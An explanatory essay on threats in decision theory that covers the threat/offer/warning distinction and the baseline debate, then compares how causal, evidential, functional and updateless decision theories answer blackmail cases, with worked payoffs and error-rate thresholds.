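# Threats in decision theory, and whether agents can be trained to refuse them

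## What a threat is, and how it differs from an offer, a warning or a deterrent

In a threat, one party (the threatener) tells another (the target) that it will do something the target dislikes unless the target gives something up. "Your money or your life" is the standard example. The threatener wants to influence what the target does, and would have no reason to do the harm if it had no hope of that. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Threats are a problem for it because giving in often looks like the best choice once a threat has been made, but the target's readiness to give in may be why the threat was made.

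The modern analysis of threats dates from the Cold War. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of a March 1959 lecture, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same art of influencing another party's choice with threats. Philosophers took up the subject in earnest after Robert Nozick published the essay "Coercion" in 1969, and much of their work has been on how to tell a threat from an offer. Someone considering the rule "never give in to threats" needs Ellsberg's analysis to see what the rule could gain them, and the philosophers' work to know when it applies.

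### A threat with numbers

In Ellsberg's game, the victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts a refusal or punishes it.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target yields | −3 | +3 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the harm | −10 | −1 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener drops the matter | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each party wants an outcome, and 0 is the outcome if nobody makes a threat. If the target yields, the target loses 3 and the threatener gains 3. Carrying out the threat lowers the target's utility by 10. It also lowers the threatener's by 1, because burning down a shop takes petrol and risks arrest.

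Game theorists work out what rational players would do by starting at the last move and reasoning backward, a method called backward induction. If the target has refused, the threatener can carry out the harm and get −1 or drop the matter and get 0, so he drops it. The target foresees this, compares −3 for yielding with 0 for refusing, and refuses. The threatener foresees her refusal, so when both players understand the game, he expects to gain nothing from a bare threat that he wouldn't get by keeping quiet.

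(There is another pair of plans that looks stable at first. The threatener plans to punish any refusal, the target plans to yield, and neither gains by changing plans alone. But the threatener's plan is free only because nobody ever makes him act on it. Put him in front of an actual refusal and he would rather walk away.)

So the threatener's problem is credibility. Ellsberg wrote that a threat has a "built-in implausibility", since carrying it out is harmful to the threatener or irrational, and he listed four ways around this. Each changes the table. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, which deletes the last row, so the target faces −3 or −10 and yields. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, and any forfeit worth more than 1 makes punishing better for him than backing down. He can leave the target unsure what would be rational for him, so she can no longer rely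 on the −1 in the table. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

The best-known account of commitment is Thomas Schelling's. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) applied rational analysis to the politics of threats, and later writers took from it the lesson that a party can gain by having fewer options. The threatener in the table, for example, does better with the last row removed. In practice, as Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment*, many territories are not worth a war, so the hard part of threatening war over them is to avoid sounding like a bluff. Schelling observed that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking the calculations. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, which a government can reconsider.

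A machine that nobody can stop is the extreme version of binding oneself. It works only if the target learns of it before she chooses. A doomsday device that its owner keeps secret deters no one, and a letter announcing the device is no use if the target has already left for the day and told everyone she won't be reading her post. (She may have bound herself first, and what happens when both sides do this is a nastier problem.)

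Reputation can also make a threat credible, without any machinery. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller has a character called Wedge threaten to punch another, Biggs, if he takes the last slice of pizza. Biggs values the slice at 5 and going without at 0, and the punch would bring him down to −10. Wedge gains nothing by throwing the punch, since the pizza would land on the floor and she would probably be arrested. Schiller argues that her threat could still be credible for either of two reasons. She might be a sadist or have poor impulse control, and so prefer to punch, or she might expect to play "take the pizza" many more times and want future rivals to remember this one. In the table above, punishing a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, and a later victim who yields raises it by 3. The threatener therefore gains on average if punishing today raises the chance that one later target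 yields by more than a third.

Threats also differ from promises in what the person making them has to do if they succeed, which helps to explain why people make threats. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Schelling's book, points out that a successful threat never has to be carried out, whereas a successful promise has to be kept. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* make the same point. Buying the target's 3 units would cost money every time, but a threatener who expects the target to yield expects to spend nothing.

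### How likely the harm has to be

None of these devices has to make the harm certain. Suppose the target thinks that, if she refuses, the threatener will carry it out with probability *p*. To find the expected utility of refusing, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

*p* × (−10) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −10*p*

Yielding gives her −3 for sure, so it has the higher expected utility when 10*p* is greater than 3, that is, when *p* is above 3/10. This threshold is the critical risk, and in general it equals the loss from yielding divided by the harm.

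The term is Ellsberg's, though he introduced it for a different decision. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, wanted to know how strongly the Soviet Union would have to expect an American nuclear attack before it preferred to strike first. Call the Soviet payoff *a* if neither side strikes, *b* if the Soviet Union strikes first and *c* if the United States does. The Soviet Union is indifferent between waiting and striking when the probability of an American attack is

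(*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *c*)

Now let *a* be refusing without suffering the harm (0), *b* be yielding (−3) and *c* be refusing and suffering the harm (−10). The formula gives a critical risk of 3/10. Ellsberg wanted American planners to keep the Soviet Union's critical risk high, because if it were low, even an ambiguous alarm could make a first strike look rational. Similarly, the lower a target's critical risk, the less convincing a threatener needs to be.

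*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works, gives a starker example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. At face value, Bob's critical risk is only 1/10, which shows that a threat doesn't need much credibility when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

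But the essay also argues that $1,000 may badly understate what giving in would cost Bob, since paying encourages other people to threaten him. In the table, if yielding once brings one further demand of the same size, which the target also pays, she loses 6 by yielding and the critical risk becomes 6/10. With three further demands she loses 12, which is more than the threatened harm, so she should refuse even if she is sure of being punished.

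That calculation already covers more than a single act. An act is what the target does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule that fixes in advance what she does in every situation of some kind. The value of a policy depends on how often those situations come up, which may itself depend on the policy. Suppose a hundred would-be threateners can all tell what her rule is. If her rule is to yield, all hundred threaten her and she loses 300. If her rule is to refuse, and *k* of them threaten anyway and carry out the harm, she loses 10*k*, so refusing is the better policy as long as *k* is below 30. Yet each time she faces one of those *k*, who is certain to punish refusal, she would lose 3 by yielding and 10 by refusing. Rival decision theories disagree about which comparison should settle her choice.

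### Testing the definition

So far the table has shown who is threatening whom. Real proposals don't come with a table, and quite different kinds of statement can take the form "if you do that, something bad will happen".

Warnings are the easiest to distinguish from threats, because someone giving a warning corrects the listener's picture of the situation, while a threatener tries to alter the situation itself. In Schiller's example, a man halfway across a rope bridge sees a friend step onto the far end and shouts that the bridge will break if she tries to cross. Like a threatener, he is trying to change what she does by telling her about a bad consequence, but he is only correcting her picture of the situation. The distinction holds even when the speaker's own body will do the damage. "If you come any closer, I'm going to zap you" is a warning if the speaker's sweater is full of static,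 but a threat if the speaker is holding a weapon.

A counterfactual test captures this. Suppose the speaker knew that nothing he said or did would ever change the listener's behaviour. Would he still do the harm, or arrange for it to happen? The bridge breaks under anyone who steps on it, and the sweater shocks everyone alike. The robber, facing people who never hand over money whatever he does, has no reason to shoot them for refusing. (He might shoot them to get at their wallets, but that is plain robbery and he needn't announce it.)

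The test also identifies disguised threats. In Schiller's example, a parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema tells a child, as if commenting on the schedule, that there may not be time for ice cream afterwards. The remark is a threat if there would be plenty of time and the parent would happily buy the ice cream were the child determined to see the film regardless.

Whether a strike is a threat depends on the strikers' alternatives. If some workers have better offers elsewhere and would leave at the current wage anyway, telling the employer so is information. If they would keep working for an employer who they knew would never raise pay, then the strike, which costs them wages too, has no purpose except to make him raise it, and it passes the test as a threat. The same distinction applies to White's example, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, of a car buyer who says he will go elsewhere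 unless the dealer includes the extended warranty. He may mean it, or he may want this car at this price and be bluffing.

A protection racket is clearly a threat if the people collecting the money are the ones who burn the shops, because they would have no reason to set fires if no shopkeeper ever paid. By contrast, a guide who has no control over the bandits on a road and charges a merchant for an escort past them is making an offer, since the bandits would be there without him.

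Legal penalties are harder to classify. If a state knew that the prospect of prison would never affect anyone's conduct, it might still lock up violent people to keep them off the streets, or because it thinks they deserve it. To that extent, the penalty isn't a threat. A parking fine is a threat by this test, because its whole purpose is to change where people park. When applying the test, we have to imagine that no driver would respond to the fine, not just the one who gets the ticket, because a state may fine someone who will never change as an example to others. A racketeer may burn down one stubborn shopkeeper's shop for the same reason.

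A bank might vow to burn its own cash if anyone robs it. If robbers ignored such vows, the bank would have no reason to burn anything, so the counterfactual test classes the vow as a threat. Most people would call it a deterrent, a distinction the test cannot detect. The bank's ownership of the cash doesn't settle the matter either. White considers someone who tries to get a date by threatening to destroy the only copy of his own book manuscript, knowing that the other person would hate to see him ruin his career. This is a threat even though the manuscript is his to destroy.

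The two differ in how the target would fare if she had nothing to do with the speaker. The woman with the unwanted admirer would have had a free evening and a clear conscience, and now she has to give up one of them. The robber would have had no cash from the bank, so he loses nothing by staying away. This suggests a second condition, that a threat leaves the target below her baseline whichever option she chooses, as −3 and −10 are both below 0 in the table. A deterrent lets her stay at her baseline by not harming the party who issued it.

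*Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly distinguishes extortion from retaliation, which is harm that follows only if the other party first does something uncooperative or harmful. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to use it after she uses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Bob's position after a refusal is slightly worse, because he now stands to lose $11,000, so his critical risk drops from 1/10 to 1/11. The button protects him by making Alice less willing to threaten him, and it costs her nothing if she never does.

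### The baseline problem

The second condition depends heavily on the baseline, the outcome against which a proposal counts as harm or benefit. Philosophers have disagreed for fifty years about what the baseline should be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that threats and offers share one structure, in which P will bring about some consequence if and only if Q does a certain thing. "Your money or your life" could come from a mugger or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. We can tell which it is by comparing the outcome Q likes less with what would normally happen. The mugger is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets normally stay unharmed. A travel agent who asks for payment is only making an offer, since people normally don't get a holiday without paying.

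Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The phrase is ambiguous, because "expected" can mean predicted or morally required. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a particular thing. This is an offer relative to the predicted baseline, in which the beating happens as usual, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, in which the owner doesn't beat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

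Michael Gorr replied that if preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines agree. This has the strange implication that a power company coerces people when it cuts them off for not paying, since everyone would like free electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr's account implies that if Jones can't stand Smith's television watching and Smith will alter it for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones, and Gorr accepted a conclusion of that sort.

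Alan Wertheimer allowed that different questions about coercion may call for different baselines, but he mainly used a moral test, on which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. This fits many ordinary judgements. In White's example, a private investigator and a police detective each refuse to look into a jewel theft unless they are paid $1,000. The detective already owes the victim an investigation, so only the detective's proposal counts as a threat. Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports an objection from those who reject a moral baseline, which is that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, however legitimate the order.

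The moral baseline also suits decision theory poorly, because the theory is supposed to apply to agents with any goals, including agents with no morals, who can still face threats and want to know whether to yield. Even people who have morals may disagree about what the moral baseline is. When firefighters strike, the union and the city can each accuse the other of holding the public hostage. Suppose a business makes 10 at the old wage, 6 at the new wage and 0 during a strike. If the baseline is work at the old wage, both 6 and 0 are losses, and the union is making a threat. If the baseline is that nobody owes anybody labour, 6 is a gain from 0, and the union is making an offer to sell labour.

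Predicted baselines can also make a poorer offer count as a threat. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) presents Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but has only made them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman proposed using as the baseline the situation the recipient would be in if the proposer had not specially interfered with her. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages to people stranded on an island. If they happened to be stranded, the wage is an offer, though perhaps an exploitative one. If the employer is stopping them from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because without him they would be on the mainland. Under this baseline, the protection racket also correctly counts as a threat, even on a street where the gang has been burning shops for so long that everybody predicts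 fires.

Some accounts of coercion don't use a baseline. Joel Feinberg looked at how much pressure the target feels, so extremely tempting offers can count as coercion. This makes his test unsuitable for a rule of refusal, which would then turn down the best offers. Grant Lamond looked at whether the pressure comes from an intention to set back the target's interests. His test is close to the counterfactual test, because a threatener proposes the harm only for its effect on the target.

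### Is "threat" just a name for what one shouldn't pay?

Decision theorists who argue over the slogan "don't respond to blackmail" on internet forums have raised a deeper worry about the baseline in which the threatener leaves the target alone. By the time she has to choose, he has already made the threat, so both of them know the baseline didn't happen. They ask why it should matter more than any other situation that didn't happen, such as one in which a passing stranger gave her $1,000. If it doesn't, threats and trades are hard to tell apart. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concedes that the payoffs in extortion match those in bargaining over gains from trade, because in both cases two parties haggle over how much one will pay the other to avoid an outcome that is bad for both. Any threatener can therefore describe his threat as an offer. If he threatens to blow up the target's car, for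 example, he can say he is offering to leave it intact for a fee.

On this view, the slogan leaves out the hard step, which is working out that cooperating would be a mistake. Some part of a person's mind reaches that conclusion about a proposal, and she experiences it as a sense that the proposal is blackmail. Saying "I refuse because it's blackmail" adds nothing, since she had already decided to refuse when she came to see it as blackmail.

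This seems right about the slogan but too pessimistic about the concept. One reply is that the target's own disposition can affect whether the threatener stays silent. If she had been the sort of person who never pays, and the threatener had known it, he would probably have left her alone. But no disposition of hers would have made the stranger appear with $1,000. The relevant baseline is one that her own policy could have brought about.

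A related reply is that paying a blackmailer gives him and others a reason to look for more secrets, whereas buying from a trader gives him and others a reason to stock more of what the target likes. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses this difference to explain why extortion and bargaining feel so different despite their matching payoffs. The target wants the blackmailer to pick on somebody else, but she wants the trader to come back. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's moral views or require her to have already decided whether to pay.

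These replies don't solve the problem. They replace the question of what is normal with the question of how a person's behaviour depends on what he expects from the other party. That is a factual question, but it concerns a situation that never occurred, and the answer can depend on the speaker's character. Suppose a man standing by a pond where a child is drowning asks her father for $1,000 to pull her out. If he is a decent man who would have rescued her for nothing had he thought the father couldn't pay, he is making a threat. If he doesn't care about children and would otherwise have walked on, then by the counterfactual test he is offering to sell a rescue. Many people find that second answer hard to accept, and the case for the moral baseline is strongest here.

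The answer also gives people a reason to become worse. A threatener who trains himself to enjoy burning shops can truthfully say that he would burn this one anyway, and present his demand as an offer to abstain. A natural response is to ask whether he would have cultivated the taste if shopkeepers never paid. If he wouldn't have, the taste is part of the threat. But the target then needs to know his history as well as his preferences, because the same demand would be an offer if he had been born with the taste.

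Some cases remain unclear. Nineteenth-century railways put deliberately uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would pay for second. The discomfort looks like a threat, because the company would have no reason to make the benches so bad if no passenger ever upgraded. But a third-class passenger is still better off than with no railway. Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are another borderline case. *Factors of extortion scenarios* counts them as technically extortion when applied to a pure egoist, though almost everyone has reason to support them.

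### What a target must know before she refuses

A rule for refusing threats therefore needs more than a list of forbidden words. The target has to work out whether the speaker controls the harm and whether he would do it anyway. She also has to judge whether paying would leave her below a baseline that she could defend to others. Without that requirement, a robber who ignores "threats" could apply his rule to the bank's vow and to the criminal law. The two sides will very often disagree about whether something is a deterrent or a threat, and if each interprets the rule in its own favour, many threats will be carried out.

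She also has to know whether the speaker took her likely response into account. An extortionist who sends the same letter to a million addresses has formed no view about her in particular, so her own refusal could not have kept the letter from arriving, although widespread refusal might put him out of business. A reputation for refusing could have helped against a thief who studied her for months and chose her because she looked like someone who pays.

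A target can mistake a threat for a warning or an offer, or mistake either of those for a threat. People who make threats have good reason to encourage such mistakes by presenting their demands as forecasts or favours. A target who mistakes a threat for a warning pays 3 and makes further demands more likely. One who mistakes an honest offer for a threat loses the gains from a trade. One who mistakes a true warning for a threat, and defies it on principle, loses the full 10 without discouraging anybody, since the bridge was going to break whatever her policy was.

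## What each decision theory says about giving in

Suppose the target has made none of these mistakes. She has correctly recognised a threat, the threatened harm would be far worse than meeting the demand, and the threatener cannot back down. Whether she should give in still depends on how she ought to make decisions in general, which decision theorists disagree about.

The main proposals are causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory (CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT). Under all four, the target of a threat should maximise expected utility, but their supporters disagree about what she should imagine when she asks what would happen if she refused. She could treat the threatener's letter as fixed, since she has already received it, or she could imagine a world in which the threatener expected a refusal and never wrote to her.

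### The four rules

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act *a*, for an agent who has observed *x*, as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of *o* in the situation she imagines when she considers doing *a*. CDT, EDT and FDT differ in how they interpret the arrow.

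Evidential decision theorists interpret it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she learns she did *a*, on top of everything she has already observed, and asks how good that news would be. Writing *V* for the value of the outcome and E for an expected value, she picks the act with the highest

**EDT:** E(*V* | *Obs* = *x*, *Act* = *a*)

(She leaves out any act to which she gives probability 0, because she can't work out what follows from learning something she is certain is false.)

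Causal decision theorists object that an act can be good news without doing any good. Imagine someone who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we might guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. It doesn't follow that taking the $1 would make her rich. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, CDT takes the probabilities of outcomes to depend on the act causally, and not merely as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares express this with an operator called "do", which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, sets her act to *a* by hand, updates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone:

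**CDT:** E(*V* | *Obs* = *x*, do(*Act* = *a*))

FDT is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. They keep Pearl's operator but apply it at a different point in the graph. The agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes in her beliefs and observations and returns an act. She pictures that function returning something else, and updates everything that depends on it:

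**FDT:** E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* stands for her beliefs and *G* for her graph. The observation *x* has moved inside the function, which changes how the agent uses it. A CDT agent takes *x* as settled and asks what she can still bring about. An FDT agent uses *x* only to identify the output she is choosing, which is the one her procedure gives when it receives *x*. She doesn't assume that she would still have observed *x* if that output had been different.

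Her graph also has to show more than causes. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Someone who predicts the agent by modelling how she thinks is computing the same function as she is, more or less accurately. So when an FDT agent imagines acting differently, she imagines the prediction changing too. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down whatever a calculator shows. Coincidence doesn't count, because if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

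An FDT agent has to reason about what would happen if a fixed function returned a different output on the same input. That is logically impossible, just as 6288 + 1048 couldn't have come to anything but 7336, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, and they call deriving one from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the blackmail cases, though, it's fairly clear what the graphs should look like.

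UDT came first. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string *X* that holds all its memories and sensory data. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the agent begins by ignoring *X*. It goes through every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy, and calculates

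**UDT:** EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Each *E* is a possible history of the world, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows *f*. The agent first finds the policy with the highest total, then looks up what that policy prescribes for *X*.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces UDT to two ideas. The agent chooses a whole policy before taking any observation into account, and it considers each option by imagining that its algorithm's output changes wherever someone runs or predicts the algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses whole policies, although as far as they can tell this matters only in some multi-agent problems.

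### Mechanical Blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She writes a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She would like the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter. Should the target pay?

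Yudkowsky and Soares call this Mechanical Blackmail. It is a threat in the strict sense, because a blackmailer whose targets never pay would have no reason to publish a secret that ruins her too. They describe how three agents would respond. Carl follows CDT, Eve follows EDT, and Fiona follows FDT. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

Carl has the letter, so the program is running. In his graph, the blackmailer's decision to start it lies upstream of his choice, and do(*Act* = *refuse*) leaves it as it was. He compares:

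- pay: −1,000
- refuse: −1,000,000

He pays.

Eve arrives at the same place by asking which act would be better news. If she has the letter and learns that she will refuse, she learns that the secret is about to come out, which is worth −1,000,000. If she learns that she will pay, she learns that she is out $1,000. So she pays as well. (Strictly speaking, a perfect blackmailer never writes to someone who will refuse. If Eve is certain that the blackmailer is perfect, then once the letter has come she gives refusing probability 0 and leaves it out, so paying is the only option she has left. If she allows for the tiniest chance of a mistake, refusing comes back into consideration at −1,000,000. She pays either way.)

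The blackmailer can follow this reasoning as easily as anyone, so she starts the program, and Carl and Eve lose $1,000 each.

Fiona asks what would happen if her procedure, on receiving the letter, returned *pay*, and what would happen if it returned *refuse*. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so in Fiona's hypotheticals it changes along with the output:

- pay: the letter comes with probability 1, so she expects −1,000 × 1 = −1,000
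- refuse: the letter comes with probability 0, so she expects −1,000,000 × 0 = 0

She refuses, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, leaves her alone.

A UDT agent has two possible inputs, a letter or no letter, and two possible outputs, so there are four policies to evaluate.

| Policy | Does the letter come? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | No | 0 |
| Pay only if the letter comes | Yes | −1,000 |
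| Pay whether or not the letter comes | Yes | −1,000 |
| Pay only if no letter comes | No | −1,000 |

The formula covers every mapping from observations to actions, including implausible ones in which the agent pays $1,000 without receiving a letter. The best policy is never to pay, so an agent that follows it refuses when a letter arrives.

Fiona thinks that if she imagines deciding differently, she should also imagine an excellent predictor of her decisions making a different prediction. She can think this without believing that she can change the past, and she knows that no signal travels from her decision back to the blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein describe such an agent as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the threat or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. Many decision theorists would reply that Fiona is lucky to be irrational. In *On Functional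 Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says the standard view is that irrational people do better in some situations, and he gives blackmail as an example.

### Why committing in advance isn't enough

Carl knows that refusers do better, but he can't use this knowledge once the letter has come. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an earlier version of the case, called Counterfactual Blackmail. The target is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has obtained its source code, and can predict it perfectly, develops a virus that will crash the market and cost both him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system wires him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is sure the system will pay. If the system follows CDT, it pays once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.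 But if a CDT agent could decide beforehand what sort of system the researcher would face, it would build one that refuses, and it would even pay for the chance to bind itself.

This suggests a simple repair, which is to have a CDT agent always do what it would have committed itself to do. An agent loses nothing by choosing among policies, because "do whatever looks best given what I see" is one of the policies it can choose. With this repair, a CDT agent refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail.

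Soares and Fallenstein argue that the repair is incomplete, using a variant called Retro Blackmail. The researcher copies the system's original code, and the system then has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Clearly it should turn itself into a refuser, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would leave it alone. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's decision depends on what his copy would do, which nothing the agent does now can causally affect. If the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus regardless, so the agent should remain able to pay. Refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying, so it might spend as much as $49 million to stop anyone from turning it into a refuser.

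Even committing itself on its first day wouldn't help, because the original code already exists by then. To escape, the agent has to recognise that the copy will reason the same way and reach the same conclusion about whether to rewrite itself. This requires it to account for subjunctive dependence as well as choose policies, and FDT and UDT agents do both.

### XOR Blackmail

So far Carl and Eve have agreed, but they disagree about a case in Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a certain letter. The letter says that he sent it because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and is going to pay, or she has termites and isn't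 going to pay. Logicians call this kind of condition an exclusive or (XOR), so the case is known as XOR Blackmail.

Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives, and suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake.

| | Termites (*p*) | No termites (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on receiving the letter | No letter, −1,000,000 | Letter, −1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, −1,000,000 | No letter, 0 |

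Eve has the letter, so she looks only at the cells with a letter. She pays, because paying means she is in the top right cell and loses $1,000, while refusing means she is in the bottom left and loses $1,000,000.

Carl's payment has no effect on termites, which are either in the house already or not. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to having termites after reading the letter. His expected payoff in dollars is −1,000,000*q* − 1,000 if he pays and −1,000,000*q* if he refuses. Paying is $1,000 worse whatever *q* is, so he refuses.

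Fiona compares whole rows. The output of her procedure changes whether the letter comes, but it doesn't change *p*:

- pay: −1,000,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)
- refuse: −1,000,000*p*

If *p* is 10%, paying is worth −100,900 and refusing −100,000. She refuses, as does a UDT agent, who compares the same two rows. (Levinstein and Soares charge Fiona the $1,000 even when she has termites, although a payer with termites would get no letter. This makes the gap exactly $1,000 and doesn't affect the verdict.)

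Carl and Fiona refuse for different reasons, because they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose both have termites and both got the letter. Carl thinks the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which means that a predictor who is never wrong would have been wrong. Fiona thinks the predictor would have foreseen her payment and not sent her the letter.

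Eve's payment doesn't kill any termites, though it's easy to sympathise with her, because people who pay do turn out to have none. Her willingness to pay only makes the letter come when her house is fine. The philosopher David Lewis had this in mind when he accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. He relied on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave a further $1,000 behind. EDT agents leave the $1,000, but so do FDT agents, so Lewis's example doesn't isolate what is wrong with EDT. The termite letter isolates it better.

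The standard defense of EDT in many cases like this is that an agent who knows herself well enough already knows which way she is inclined, so her act gives her no further evidence about its causes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help Eve. Even if she knows she is inclined to pay, getting the letter and paying still means she has no termites, while getting the letter and refusing means she does.

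The mistake can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an investor sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. An investor that refuses expects to lose 0.4% of $150 million, or $0.6 million. One that pays expects to lose that amount plus $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal, or $100.2 million in total.

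Despite its name, XOR Blackmail isn't a threat, because the sender doesn't control the termites and isn't proposing to release them or call them off. If he knew that no letter could ever influence a homeowner, the same houses would still have termites. Yudkowsky objects to the name for this reason in *termite dilemma*, and he adds that refusers can benefit from the letter. They receive it only if they have termites, so it gives them a free warning, and they still have the $1,000 to spend on an exterminator.

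| | Mechanical Blackmail (a threat) | XOR Blackmail (not a threat) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT | Pays | Pays |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| UDT | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent that turns down the termite letter may therefore still pay the first real blackmailer who writes to it, as Carl does.

### When the threatener makes mistakes

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never writes to Fiona, so her policy of refusing costs her nothing. Real blackmailers misjudge people, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider one who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting her to pay. If her policy is to pay, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter 0.09% of the time and loses $1,000,000 when she does, which averages to $900. She therefore refuses, even after she gets the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing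 will cost her $1,000,000.

If the blackmailer is only slightly worse at predicting, Fiona pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she does so, which looks like a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011% she would lose only $110 on average by refusing.)

They give these figures without a general rule, but it takes only a little algebra to derive one. Let *C* be the payment and *H* the harm. Let *r* be the probability that the target receives the threat if she is a refuser, and *s* the probability that she receives it if she is a payer. Assume that the threatener always punishes a refusal. Then a payer expects to lose *sC* and a refuser expects to lose *rH*. Refusing is the better policy only if *rH* is less than *sC*, that is, if

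*r* / *s* < *C* / *H*

The right-hand side is the critical risk. In Mechanical Blackmail it is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1%, so refusing is worthwhile only if payers attract more than a thousand times as many threats as refusers.

Suppose a blackmailer predicts very well but not perfectly, and threatens 99% of payers and 1% of refusers. A refuser expects to lose 1% of $1,000,000, which is $10,000. A payer expects to lose 99% of $1,000, which is $990. The ratio *r*/*s* is about 1%, ten times too high for refusing to be the better policy, so Fiona pays, and so does a UDT agent. The method is Yudkowsky and Soares's, though the figures are not, and it shows that "FDT never gives in" is false in general. Their claim that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas" is true when the predictor is nearly perfect or the demand is large compared with the harm.

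How accurate the predictor has to be varies greatly with the demand. If the threatener misjudges payers and refusers at the same rate *e*, then *r* is *e* and *s* is 1 − *e*, and refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below *C* / (*C* + *H*).

| Case | Payment | Harm | Refuse only if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Alice's demand on Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 9% |
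| The threat with payoffs −3 and −10 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 40% |

In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing is worthwhile even if the researcher predicts the agent's response only slightly better than a coin toss would. Refusing is easier to justify when the demand is large relative to the threatened harm. When the demand is modest and the harm is enormous, even a policy-based theory will usually recommend paying.

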